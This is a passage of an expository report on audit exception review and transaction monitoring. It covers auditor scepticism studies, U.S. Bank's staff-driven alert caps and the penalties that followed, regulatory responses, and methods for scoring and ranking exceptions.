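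Experienced auditors may keep discounting alarms in situations that don't justify it. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) argue that auditors learn over their careers to avoid accusing honest companies, because a false accusation does immediate harm and detecting fraud brings few rewards. They asked 31 auditors, with an average of 24 years' experience, to read chief executives' answers to financial analysts and decide whether the results under discussion were fraudulent. Each auditor judged four companies, for a total of 124 judgements.

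The researchers drew the excerpts from five fraudulent and five honest companies and told the auditors about this even split. The auditors still did worse on the fraudulent companies, where their accuracy did not exceed 50%. Accuracy exceeded 50% on both fraudulent and honest companies when the researchers briefly explained that people who deceive often feel discomfort and asked the auditors to look for signs of it in the answers.

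The auditors knew that fraud was common in this sample, so discounting their suspicions to match the actual odds would not explain why they missed it. Deception is hard to detect, but difficulty alone should cause false alarms as well as missed fraud. The instruction gave the auditors a specific sign to look for, which is more useful than general advice to be sceptical. A monitoring team could similarly give reviewers a short description of what a true exception usually looks like, although the auditors in this experiment were not working through a queue of alerts.

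### Auditors who inherit a test

The people who review exceptions rarely write the rules that flag them. In large audits, a central team often tests all transactions and passes the anomalies to the auditors on the engagement. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2023; published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2025), Li, Brazel and colleagues asked whether auditors respond less to a warning from a test that somebody else developed.

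In the study, 173 auditors in the Netherlands, with an average of 4.5 years' experience, each worked on the accounts of an imaginary company. Its reported sales had grown in line with its budget, its industry and related accounts, but measures such as its number of customers had fallen sharply, a known red flag for fraud. The researchers told everyone that the work was about to go over budget and the filing deadline was close. Participants then decided whether to do more testing, and said what they would ask the client's managers or tell their own managers.

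One group helped develop the charts that displayed these figures. Its members described what data they would use, made one chart, and were told that they had supposedly spent many hours on the rest. A second group was told that a colleague called Sam had made the charts. A third group also got a memo describing the hours and checks that had gone into Sam's charts. A fourth group got the same materials and had to imagine being Sam. The researchers combined the third and fourth groups because they responded alike. A fifth group got the underlying data without charts, while all the other groups saw identical charts.

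| Group | Chose more testing | Raised the red flag with the client or their manager |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developed the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The gap between 54% and 26% is large, but the two groups had only 69 people in total. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap is 6 to 50 percentage points. The difference in raising the red flag, 37% against 21%, was only marginally significant.

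The memo's effect depends on the measure. In *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, a press release from NC State, where he works, Brazel calls 34% "substantially better" than the 26% without a memo, but the working paper shows that this difference was not statistically significant. The better evidence for the memo is that 47% of those who received it raised the red flag, compared with 21% of those who did not. This benefit appeared only in the half of participants who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. Because that result comes from small subgroups, firms should treat it as a lead for further research.

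None of the three processes explains these results well. The participants judged a single case, so they had no stream of similar flags to get used to, and everyone faced the same time pressure. The groups also had about the same confidence in the charts' reliability and were about equally likely to notice the inconsistency. The researchers attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that a test is one's own and that one is responsible for its findings. Participants who had developed the charts reported somewhat more of this feeling (4.7 versus 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10), and the researchers' statistical analysis linked it to the extra testing.

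Auditors without any charts raised the red flag 53% of the time, more than twice as often as those who inherited them. They also spent about 42% longer on the data than those who had developed the charts. Inheriting a finished analysis may save effort partly because people examine less of the evidence themselves. This is a concern for monitoring because almost every reviewer of exceptions inherits the analysis. A company could at least tell reviewers why a rule exists and how it was tested, and involve some of them in revising it.

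These auditors noticed the problem but often did nothing about it, so training them to notice more would not fix this and might even do harm. Mays Business School's *Spotting problems vs taking action* (2025) describes two studies, one of auditors' natural attitudes to risk and another that induced different mindsets experimentally. In both, the mindsets that best helped auditors recognise problems differed from those that best helped them act. Being alert to risk also makes people think about the personal risks of speaking up, such as a supervisor's disapproval.

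### Penalties for finding nothing

Auditors have some reason to fear that disapproval. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* that supervisors judge an investigation by its result. According to IFAC's *Research Insights: Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, supervisors rewarded auditors who followed up an inconsistency and found a misstatement, but gave significantly lower evaluations to those who found an innocent explanation. The effect persisted when the auditor had kept the supervisor informed, and even when the supervisor had approved the work.

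Judging reviewers by what an investigation finds is a poor method, because they cannot know the result before they investigate. If 4.3% of exceptions are true, even a reviewer who makes every decision correctly will usually find nothing. True faults are rare in ordinary audits too. In an early version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer report that 26% of the auditors in their experiment had never detected a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to readers of the accounts).

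Other researchers dispute that supervisors penalise auditors for finding nothing. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues point out that these auditors could receive lower evaluations either because supervisors punish failure or because they reward success. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effects of investigating, finding a misstatement and going over budget. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalise those who found nothing, even when the investigation exceeded its budget. The researchers conclude that auditors benefit from investigating.

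The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Suppose a supervisor gives 7 points out of 10 to an auditor who finds a misstatement, and 5 both to one who investigates and finds nothing and to one who never investigates. On these invented scores, investigating carries no penalty, but the incentive is weak. With a 4.3% chance of success, it raises the expected score by less than a tenth of a point and takes hours of extra work. Audit firms also rank staff of similar experience against each other, so an auditor who finds nothing can lose a bonus or promotion to a luckier colleague. Frequent false positives can therefore discourage investigation even if Marshall and colleagues are right about how supervisors behave.

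### When rewards help

If supervisors undervalue investigations that find nothing, rewarding those investigations might help. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this in three experiments, which NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* summarises. They call an investigation "costly skepticism" if it was justified, used extra time or money, and found nothing wrong.

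In the first experiment, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience read that they had carried out such an investigation earlier in the audit. Half were told they had received a good evaluation for it, and the rest a middling one. All then examined accounts containing a minor, moderate or severe red flag. The auditors with good evaluations were less likely to act on the red flag. They recognised that severe red flags were more inconsistent with the accounts than minor ones, but did not respond more strongly to them. Questionnaires suggested that the good evaluation had surprised these auditors, and that they preferred not to put it at risk with another investigation.

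The second experiment included 36 professional auditors and 52 graduate students in accounting. The professionals reacted as before, but rewarded students became more likely to follow up the red flag. The researchers infer that auditors learn at work to see such rewards as luck. In the third experiment, half of the 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported justified investigations, whatever the result. These students identified and investigated more red flags than the others.

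The second experiment showed that students may not behave like professionals, so the third is weak evidence about practising auditors. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues provide better evidence: consistent rewards made the practising auditors in their study more sceptical, except when false positives were frequent. Together, the results favour consistent rewards over occasional bonuses, and suggest that consistent rewards work best with a reasonably accurate tool.

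Supervisors respond to incentives as well. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer surveyed 127 audit supervisors, who gave better evaluations for justified but fruitless investigations if they expected their own superiors to reward them for doing so. Supervisors who had worked in places where colleagues consult each other also tended to give better evaluations. *A Matter of Perspective*, a conference paper, reports an experiment with a simpler intervention. Supervisors who had to consider the junior auditor's point of view before writing an evaluation were more generous when a justified investigation found nothing.

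A company that adopts such a policy needs to reward good decisions rather than the number of investigations. Otherwise reviewers can earn credit by investigating everything, including exceptions they have good reason to think are harmless, and the shortage of time gets worse.

### How far the results carry over to audit queues

The audit experiments tested relevant professionals, but on a task unlike routine exception review. Participants made one decision about one potentially serious red flag. A reviewer of payment exceptions might make 30 decisions a day for months, most of them about small sums. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about habituation, which takes time to develop, and the 28-point gap in one hypothetical case does not show how many exceptions real reviewers ignore.

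The clinical study covers years of real work, but its alerts appear while a clinician is treating a patient, whereas an audit exception can usually wait until the reviewer is free. Alerts that arrive within minutes of each other are therefore probably less of a problem in audit. Repeats are likely to matter in both settings, because a second copy of a resolved flag adds no information. Together with the experiments on students and auditors, this evidence best supports the explanation that reviewers neglect exceptions because they have reason to give them less weight, although overloaded departments plainly run short of time as well.

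Reviewers who have learned to distrust a system's exceptions may still assume that the records it passes are sound, so they could ignore real problems it flags and also fail to look for those it misses. Li warns that a very large dataset can create the illusion that nothing is missing from the results, and so make auditors less inclined to look for further evidence.

The biggest difference between air traffic controllers and reviewers is feedback. Controllers soon see whether two aircraft were on course to meet. A reviewer who closes a true exception without investigating may never find out, and the company's records will count it as a false positive. The invoice rule from the first section raised 200 exceptions a month, 32 of them true. If reviewers properly investigate a random quarter of the 200 and close the rest as harmless, they should find about eight true exceptions. The rule's recorded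 precision falls from 16% to 4%, although the rule has not changed. Reviewers and managers who trust that figure will have even less reason to investigate the next month's exceptions.

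## How organisations suppress exceptions to fit their staff

A company whose reviewers cannot keep up can hire more of them, write better rules, or set the system to raise fewer exceptions. The last option is the quickest and cheapest, and it is often justified, since a rule that flags thousands of harmless records needs changing. It becomes dangerous when managers choose settings that produce only as many exceptions as their staff can review, without checking what the system no longer flags.

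### Four ways to shorten the list

The simplest method is to raise a threshold. If the company with the $50,000 invoice rule raised its limit to $75,000, all three of the $62,000 invoices in the first section would drop off the list, including the one that a manager paid in breach of the policy. Raising a threshold hides every record between the old and new limits, whether sound or faulty. If the company keeps its old settings, an auditor can rerun the old rule and list everything the new one misses, but can't tell from the settings why somebody changed them.

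A cap limits the number of exceptions directly. The system might rank accounts by how unusual they look and show reviewers the top 500 each month. The score an account needs to make the list then rises and falls with the amount of unusual activity. If 600 accounts score above 80 in March and 900 do in April, reviewers don't see 100 of them in March and 400 in April. The cap therefore hides the most accounts in the months when the most may be going wrong. An exception count that stays nearly constant while the business grows is the sign of a cap.

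A suppression window blocks further exceptions about the same account, supplier or device for a set period after the first. This works well for exact repeats but badly if it also blocks new activity, because an account that has just produced a true exception is probably more likely than most to produce another. Blocked exceptions may never enter the list, so an auditor has to rerun the rules without the window to find them unless the software logs them. A safer design adds the new activity to the existing case, where the reviewer can still see it.

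Siemens's auditors could disable entire groups of controls. Disabling a rule hides every fault that no other rule catches. The rule's exception count falls to zero, which is easy to spot in a chart of exceptions by rule but not in a monthly total. Someone who sees only the zero may conclude that the company has fixed the problem.

All four methods improve the figures that managers usually watch. The backlog shrinks, and reviewers close more cases on time. If the hidden exceptions were less likely than the others to be true, precision rises too. Recall falls, but managers cannot tell by how much from the remaining exceptions.

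### U.S. Bank's monthly quota

The fullest public account of suppression is the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States. Its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the statement as accurate in a 2018 agreement with prosecutors. Banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more and match their monitoring and staff to their risks.

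In April 2004 the bank began monitoring transactions with SearchSpace, a commercial software system. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, then raised alerts on the accounts or customers with the highest total scores. On the vendor's advice, the bank set a fixed number of alerts a month. It could instead have reviewed everything above a score that represented a certain level of risk. Although the bank grew between 2004 and 2009, it cut the quota from 1,500 alerts a month to 500 over that period.

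In its memos, the bank typically justified the cuts by the need to concentrate on a second tool, a set of rules called queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it had only 22 queries, and it capped alerts from the six that usually produced the most, which undermined an otherwise reasonable way to divide scarce time. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting law, quotes an employee's note in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the number of query alerts reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", which the employee called "a risk item".

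For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It had about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and it paid them so little that competitors kept hiring them away.

In June 2013, the bank's wire transfer report flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. Even a 15-minute check of each customer would have occupied about 80 full-time reviewers for the month. The bank could not reasonably have investigated every flag, and it needed better flagging rules as well as more staff. But it had no written procedure for choosing which customers to review until its regulator asked about the process in April 2014, and it had no good basis for treating the customers it did not review as harmless.

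The bank also used a suppression window. After a query raised an alert on an account, no query could raise another on it for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report. According to FinCEN, a review of three queries in 2013 found that the window had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2018) against the bank cites a consultant's figure of up to 6,000, with "productive" meaning unusual activity with no reasonable explanation. On either figure, in a year the window hid about as many productive alerts from three queries as Security Blanket's quota allowed in total.

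### Testing just below the threshold

From at least 2007, the bank reviewed small samples of alerts that fell just below the cutoff, so it had evidence of what its caps excluded. This practice, called below-threshold testing, is the most direct check on whether a threshold is too high.

Suppose a bank flags every customer who receives more than $100,000 in wire transfers in a month. To test this threshold, the bank lists the customers just below it, say the 800 who received between $90,000 and $100,000. It draws 100 of them at random and gives them to investigators as ordinary cases, preferably without revealing which cases belong to the test. If 12 of the 100 lead to suspicious activity reports, the bank can estimate that 12% of the 800 customers, or 96, would do so.

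The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 7% to 20%, or 56 to 158 customers. Even if the investigators had found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 24 customers. Quadrupling the sample would roughly halve the interval's width, but an extra 300 investigations would be a lot to ask of a team that is already behind.

The bank next compares the 12% with the rate for customers above the threshold. If 13% of those customers also lead to reports, the threshold barely separates suspicious customers from ordinary ones, and the bank has no good reason to review one group and ignore the other. If the rate above the threshold is 40%, the threshold is useful, though 12% may still be too high to ignore. Where to set it depends on what reviews and missed faults cost. A bank that lowers the threshold to $90,000 should then test the next band down, because the first sample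 is weak evidence about customers who receive $60,000.

U.S. Bank's results were much worse than those in this example. By October 2009 its staff had tested 47 items that fell less than 10% outside the alert threshold, and 17 had led to reports. The anti-money-laundering officer, who ran the department, gave the rate in a memo as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. If the sample was random, the 95% interval is about 24% to 50%. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, an average of about 4% of alerts led to reports. Even at 24%, the alerts U.S. Bank ignored would have led to reports about six times as often as the ones other banks reviewed. Differences in counting are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

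Later tests gave similar results. In November 2011, the employee who ran them reported average rates of 30% to 80% for the four queries tested over the previous year, and FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. In 2013, a consultant sampled 68 accounts below the query limits and found 26 (38%) to be "productive or potentially productive". For Security Blanket, the consultant's figure was 21 of 97 (about 22%).

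The anti-money-laundering officer used the 2009 results in a memo asking for more staff. The officer projected that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports in 2009 than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff, and warned that a regulator could easily argue for reviewing more alerts. The chief compliance officer did not respond. A similar memo followed in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators. In July 2010, employees proposed reviewing customers named in subpoenas and other legal orders, which they expected to produce 340 alerts a month. The anti-money-laundering officer replied that this was "not practical" until there were staff to work them. Grand jury subpoenas are a strong lead from outside the monitoring system, so the proposal would have been valuable even if the thresholds had been right.

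### How the tests ended

Employees on the bank's tuning committee, which set the thresholds, wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have enough investigators to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead.

The committee's minutes gave a false reason, that a "majority" of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually rise above it, so investigators would reach them anyway. The employee who devised this argument had admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had risen above the threshold. The argument also didn't account for the delay before anyone reviewed them. According to the Justice Department, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to handle. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out partly because the regulator could ask to see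 them.

That regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents that listed monthly alert targets and test results. But officials did not disclose that the bank had set its caps according to its resources, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts. An examiner can therefore see the numbers without knowing that the bank chose them to limit its workload. A request to explain how the bank chose each number and to show the calculation might have been harder to evade.

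New managers did not end the practice quickly. An anti-money-laundering officer who joined in July 2012 ordered staff to remove the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 they replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to reproduce the old limit of 500, and the system then raised between 380 and 610 alerts a month. The bank did not later adjust the thresholds for risk. The caps on queries stayed until 2014.

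The chief compliance officer, who by then had a more senior post but still oversaw the programme, told the new managers that the OCC knew about the bank's practices. When the managers warned of the caps in a 2013 presentation prepared for the chief executive, the compliance officer removed the references to the caps. The former anti-money-laundering officer described the programme that year as using "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

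The practice came to light in 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting alerts. The bank's new chief risk officer hired outside lawyers to investigate. The bank had also failed for years to get the independent review of SearchSpace that the OCC had recommended. The employee who managed the system wrote the reviews and asked a colleague to sign them, explaining that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

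### What the bank had missed

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank went back over past transactions without the old limits. These look-backs produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN breaks the reports down as follows:

| Subject of the look-back | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alert caps | 987 | over $220 million |
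| Queries, in a separate exercise | 541 | over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |

About one in 11 new alerts led to a report. The rate was much lower than in the below-threshold tests, as expected from a search that went well beyond the near misses, but still more than twice the average in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. The 162 reports on high-risk customers and cash services account for more than half the money, so the number of missed reports is a poor measure of the harm a gap in monitoring does.

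The look-backs mostly covered six-month periods, but the bank had capped its alerts for at least five years. For an earlier period, April 2006 to December 2008, the consultant estimated that a Security Blanket quota of 1,000 alerts a month instead of 500 would have produced 561 more reports. That would have added at most 16,500 alerts over the 33 months, so at least 3.4% of them would have led to a report. This partly supports the bank's argument that Security Blanket's alerts led to reports less often than those from queries, but it doesn't excuse the cuts, because the rate is close to the average for all the alerts that banks in the survey reviewed.

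Prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies and agreed to defer the case in return for $528 million and continued reforms. The OCC imposed a penalty of $75 million and FinCEN one of $185 million, of which the bank had to pay $70 million to the Treasury. Because some of these sums counted towards others, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018) puts the combined total at $613 million, including a penalty from the Federal Reserve. By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improving its programme, and 228 of its staff had duties that included investigating alerts.

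FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the capped system was inadequate, and staff memos had warned that the department was overstretched. A personal fine somewhat changes the incentives of the executives who decide how many investigators to hire. They answer for the budget every year but may have left before anyone discovers what the bank missed.

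### Faults that resemble no rule

Below-threshold testing finds only near misses, so it cannot find suspicious activity that looks nothing like what the rules describe, or anything in records that the system never receives.

U.S. Bank had a gap of this kind for most of the period. From May 2009 it let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, and it did not feed their transactions into SearchSpace. The bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions in 2012, about half of them for non-customers. It rated these transfers among its riskiest products in its own documents. Lowering every threshold and testing every band would not have found any suspicious transfers by non-customers, because those transfers had no score.

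A test of invoices between $45,000 and $50,000 would likewise miss the split purchase in the first section, which consisted of two $40,000 invoices. In principle, a company can find any type of fault in its records by sampling at random from everything the rules did not flag, but this takes far more work. The invoice table in the first section has eight faults among 19,800 unflagged invoices. A random sample of 100 would have a 96% chance of missing all eight, and the company would have to review about 6,200 invoices for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

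Reports from people are an easier way to find what the rules miss, since they do not depend on the rules. U.S. Bank's branch employees filled in referral forms about suspicious Western Union transfers for years, but the anti-money-laundering department did not investigate them until June 2013. The consultant estimated from a sample that the bank had failed to file about 77 suspicious activity reports because it ignored forms from June 2009 to December 2011. A monitoring team can compare referrals, tips and subpoenas with its own exceptions, and treat any confirmed fault that no rule flagged as evidence of a gap in the rules.

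### New York's proposed ban

In December 2015, the New York Department of Financial Services proposed to outlaw cuts like those U.S. Bank had made. The draft rule prohibited institutions from changing their monitoring to avoid or minimise suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the resources to review the number of alerts. A marked-up text of the rule, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, known as Part 504, shows the original wording and what replaced it.

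The final rule, which took effect in January 2017, contains neither prohibition. Fisch and Boucher's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* lists their removal among the four notable differences from the proposal. Institutions that find that part of their system needs material improvement must instead document the problem and what they are doing about it, and let the regulator inspect the record.

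There is a good case for the ban. The number of investigators a bank employs does not indicate how much money laundering passes through it, so staffing is the wrong basis for a threshold. A clear prohibition would also help compliance officers who ask for money. U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer could only warn that a regulator might object. Under the ban, an officer in that position could have told the chief compliance officer that the bank would break the law unless it hired more investigators.

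The main difficulty is that the ban depended on motive. Suppose a bank excludes payroll transfers from a wire rule because they raise thousands of false positives. It does so partly because its investigators have no time for them, which also makes the change sensible. An examiner would have to decide which reason counted, and the minutes at U.S. Bank show how easily a committee can record a more acceptable one. A bank that feared it could never loosen a rule might also start with a high threshold or not try the rule at all. The clause applied to changes, so on its own it might not have covered a low quota that a bank had from the start.

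A more workable rule would let a bank reduce its alerts for any reason, provided it first tested a sample of the alerts it would lose and kept the results. The final text partly does this. As Justia reproduces it, institutions need thresholds designed to detect suspicious activity, documents that explain them, and continuing analysis of whether they remain relevant. They must test the system before and after they introduce it, and have policies to ensure that changes to it are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". The rule also requires funding and qualified people to review alerts, so a bank that cut its alerts because it would not pay for reviewers could still be in breach. However, the regulator would have to show that the bank's programme was inadequate, whereas under the draft the reason for the cut would have been enough.

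Each year the board or senior officers must also state that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies. The draft had required a certificate from the chief compliance officer or equivalent, with possible criminal penalties for a false one. The change is fairer to compliance officers, who often do not control their own budgets, and gives the people who do a reason to ask about staffing. All these duties still rely on honest records. Neither version would have applied to U.S. Bank, which has a national charter, because Part 504 covers institutions that New York charters or licenses.

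### Federal policy in 2026

Federal regulators now want banks to spend less time on work of little value. When FinCEN (2025) answered common questions about suspicious activity reports that October, a Treasury official promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity" and direct resources towards the greatest threats. NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions, also published the answers. They confirm that an institution does not have to document a decision not to file a report, or separately review a customer after filing one if its ordinary monitoring is suitable. The law firm Davis Polk cautions that banks must still monitor accounts according to risk.

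In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform of anti-money-laundering programmes that would let institutions move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas (FinCEN, 2026). Three other federal regulators of banks and credit unions made matching proposals, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that, under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones. These were still proposals in late October 2026. In November the FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, used similar terms to welcome another FinCEN proposal, on checking customers' backgrounds.

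This policy gives banks more room to raise thresholds, but it does not justify what U.S. Bank did. FinCEN wrote in 2018 that it had already told the industry it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless. In a closely matching example from the 2026 proposal, quoted by Paul, Weiss, an institution's programme "should not be considered reasonably designed" if its own testing shows that a type of customer or activity is high-risk and it does nothing to change its controls. For years, U.S. Bank's tests found high rates of suspicious activity below its thresholds, but it kept the caps.

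A bank whose tests repeatedly find almost nothing below a threshold has the strongest claim to the new flexibility. A bank that has never tested has a weaker claim, because it cannot tell whether the alerts it wants to drop are low-value or merely numerous. Yet the proposal might reduce that bank's incentive to test. If supervisors act only on significant or systemic failures, a bank that caps the alerts from one query for a few months may reasonably expect no penalty, and without a test nobody will know how much it missed.

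## Ranking exceptions with expert rules and suspicion scores

A company that can review only some of its exceptions can start with the most likely faults instead of switching rules off. The simplest way is to keep the existing rules and add a layer that gives each exception a suspicion score, which ranks it by how likely it is to be a real fault. Reviewers then work down the list until their time runs out. The exceptions they don't reach stay on record, and an auditor can still sample them.

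An audit in Richmond, Virginia, shows why the order in which exceptions are reviewed matters. *Continuous Monitoring* (Ali, 2026) describes how the city auditor's office searched two years of payments, covering 237,261 invoices, for duplicates. One rule looked for invoices above $500 with the same supplier, date and amount but different invoice numbers. The other looked for invoices with the same number and amount that one department had paid to different suppliers. Together, the rules flagged 5,249 invoices worth $45.2 million. The auditors followed up 204 of these, found 50 duplicates and could not classify another 17.

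That success rate can't be applied to the other 5,045 invoices because the auditors favored large sums. Excluding one $5.1 million wire transfer, the invoices they followed up averaged about $37,000, nearly five times the average for all flagged invoices. Sorting by amount is the easiest way to rank exceptions, and it makes sense in that a large duplicate costs more than a small one. But the city had already recovered the $5.1 million and 22 other duplicates before the review began, and the 27 new duplicates averaged about $5,600. People tend to notice very large errors without help, so a list sorted by amount can send reviewers to errors that somebody would have found anyway.

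### Adding up the weights

In the simplest suspicion score, an auditor gives each rule a weight, and the software adds up the weights of the rules a record breaks. Svanberg and colleagues show why weights are needed with the example of a purchasing system that flags purchases above $50,000, suppliers less than two years old, purchases without competitive bids, and suppliers in tax havens. A legitimate $75,000 purchase from a technology start-up breaks the first two rules. A $49,999 payment to a 25-month-old supplier in the Cayman Islands, made without competitive bids, breaks the other two. If every rule has a weight of 1, the purchases tie at 2. If the auditor raises the weight of the tax-haven rule to 3, the Cayman payment scores 4 and ranks higher.

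Hussein Issa, whose 2013 doctoral dissertation was an early attempt to rank audit exceptions, based his weights on a survey of accounting practitioners. Tojiboyev (2025), in *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing*, objects that a company can't repeat such a survey whenever its business changes. MindBridge (2022), which sells software for checking accounting entries, describes its risk score as a weighted average of the results of all its tests.

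A sounder way to set a weight is to compare how often faulty and sound records break the rule. In Richmond, about 26% of the duplicates involved payments without purchase orders. That looks like a useful warning sign, but if 26% of sound invoices also lacked purchase orders, it would be worthless. If only 2% of them did, a missing purchase order would be 13 times as common among duplicates and would deserve a heavy weight. In a score that adds up weights, the right weight is the logarithm of this ratio:

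```
weight = log( share of faulty records that break the rule
              / share of sound records that break the rule )
```

The logarithm is there because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of a fault, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Few companies know these shares when they start, but they can estimate them once reviewers have investigated enough exceptions and a sample of records that no rule flagged.

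Most exceptions will have the same score as many others, however carefully the company sets the weights. In the earlier example of 20 independent rules, each of which flags 0.1% of 999,000 sound records, about 19,600 records break exactly one rule and fewer than 200 break more than one. A record that breaks only one rule has that rule's weight as its score, so about 980 records tie on each rule. A reviewer with time for 1,000 exceptions would check the few records that break several rules, then spend the remaining time on whichever rule has the highest weight. The weights therefore mostly rank the rules, and the company needs details such as the size of the payment or the supplier's history to rank the records within each rule.

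### When two rules count the same evidence

Adding weights also assumes that the rules are independent. Among sound records, breaking one rule must not make breaking another more likely, and the same must hold among faulty records. But rules written by different people over many years often overlap. Suppose the company in the first section scores two of its $62,000 invoices, one for the emergency repair after a pipe burst on a Sunday and one paid by a manager who ignored the policy. The manager's supplier is new, and the weights in this example are invented.

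| Rule | Weight | Burst-pipe repair | Manager's payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No second approval | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Entered at a weekend | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Entered outside office hours | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Supplier less than three months old | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 10 | 8 |

The legitimate repair ranks above the manager's payment, which is the real fault. Every weekend entry is also outside office hours, so the repair gets points twice for being entered on a Sunday. If the company counts the Sunday only once, the repair's score drops to 7 and the manager's payment ranks first.

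The same score can mean very different chances of a fault, depending on how much the rules overlap. In the million records with 1,000 faults, suppose that two rules each catch 90% of the faults and flag 2% of the sound records. If the rules are independent, 810 faulty records and about 400 sound ones break both, so 67% of the records that break both are faulty. If the second rule is a reworded copy of the first, 900 faulty records and 19,980 sound ones break both, so only 4.3% are faulty.

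A company can look for overlap by counting how often each pair of rules flags the same record. If two rules nearly always flag the same records, the company can merge them or count only the larger weight.

### Grouping exceptions by what they concern

Issa's approach scores transactions. Perols and Murthy instead propose grouping exceptions by the person, control or transaction they concern, then assessing each group. Their design has four layers, which they illustrate with purchase order 1015.

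The monitoring layer consists of ordinary rules. It flags the order because it is large enough to need a supervisor's approval and has none, then passes on the exception with details such as the date, purchasing agent and amount over the limit. The aggregation layer links the exception to the agent, the supervisor, the supplier or the approval process itself, and calculates facts about each. For the approval process, these might include the number of breaches in the past week, whether breaches are becoming more common, and how long the control has existed.

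The evaluation layer then estimates the probability that the approval process is out of control. It can use a statistical model trained on past cases or if-then rules written by experts. Several models can assess the same process, and the decision layer combines their estimates into a single probability for the purchasing system. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the software notifies the auditor and supplies the facts behind the estimate. An auditor who wants more control can ask to see all the separate estimates and choose what to investigate.

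Grouping works well for exceptions that share a cause. The supplier price that a clerk entered wrongly produces one item instead of 300 a month, and the job role that gives 80 clerks conflicting permissions produces one instead of 80. But a reviewer who finds an innocent cause for most of a group may close all of it, and so miss a fraudulent invoice among the 300 because the wrong price seems to explain it too. The same exception can also appear in the groups for the agent, the supplier and the supervisor, so the queue may grow unless closing it in one group closes it in all of them.

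Svanberg and colleagues warn that treating thousands of events as one loses a lot of information, and that the accuracy of highly aggregated tests can be as low as 50%. Their criticism applies mainly to systems that add up transactions before testing them. Perols and Murthy's system tests each transaction first, and they suggest that auditors could review the raw exceptions in parallel to catch faults that the upper layers screen out. They assessed the design against seven published guidelines for design research, which is weaker evidence than a trial in an audit department. The statistical models would also need past examples of processes known to be out of control, and most companies have few.

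### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

Li, Chan and Kogan (2016), in *Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment*, return to scoring individual exceptions but combine the evidence with belief functions. An auditor can assign 0.6 to "fault" and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted, whereas ordinary probability would require assigning that 0.4 to "no fault". This suits broken rules because a missing approval is some reason to suspect an invoice, but doubts about that reason are not evidence that the invoice is sound. *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence* (1995) cites earlier researchers who valued the method's flexibility in combining audit evidence from several sources.

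Dempster's rule combines independent evidence. Suppose an invoice breaks two expert rules, one supporting "fault" at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. The first leaves 0.4 uncommitted and the second leaves 0.5, so the combined uncommitted share is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 supports "fault".

Now suppose the reviewer finds a matching purchase order and counts it as 0.3 in favour of "no fault", leaving 0.7 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of the old evidence by each part of the new:

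| | New evidence: no fault (0.3) | New evidence: uncommitted (0.7) |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old evidence: fault (0.8)** | contradiction, 0.24 | fault, 0.56 |
| **Old evidence: uncommitted (0.2)** | no fault, 0.06 | uncommitted, 0.14 |

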